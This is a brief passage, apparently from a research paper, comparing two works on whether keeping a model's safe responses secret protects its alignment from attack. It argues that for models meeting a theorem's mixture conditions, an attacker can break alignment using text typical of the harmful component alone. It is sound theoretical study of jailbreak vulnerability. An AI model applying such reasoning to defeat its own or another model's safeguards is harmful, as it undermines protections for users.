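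The two works differ on what an attacker needs to know. Spelda and Stritecky suggest that keeping the safe responses secret makes it hard to break a model's alignment predictably. If the model is a mixture that meets the theorem's conditions, secrecy does not provide this protection, because the theorem's prompt consists of text typical of P−, which an attacker could write without knowing the safe responses.
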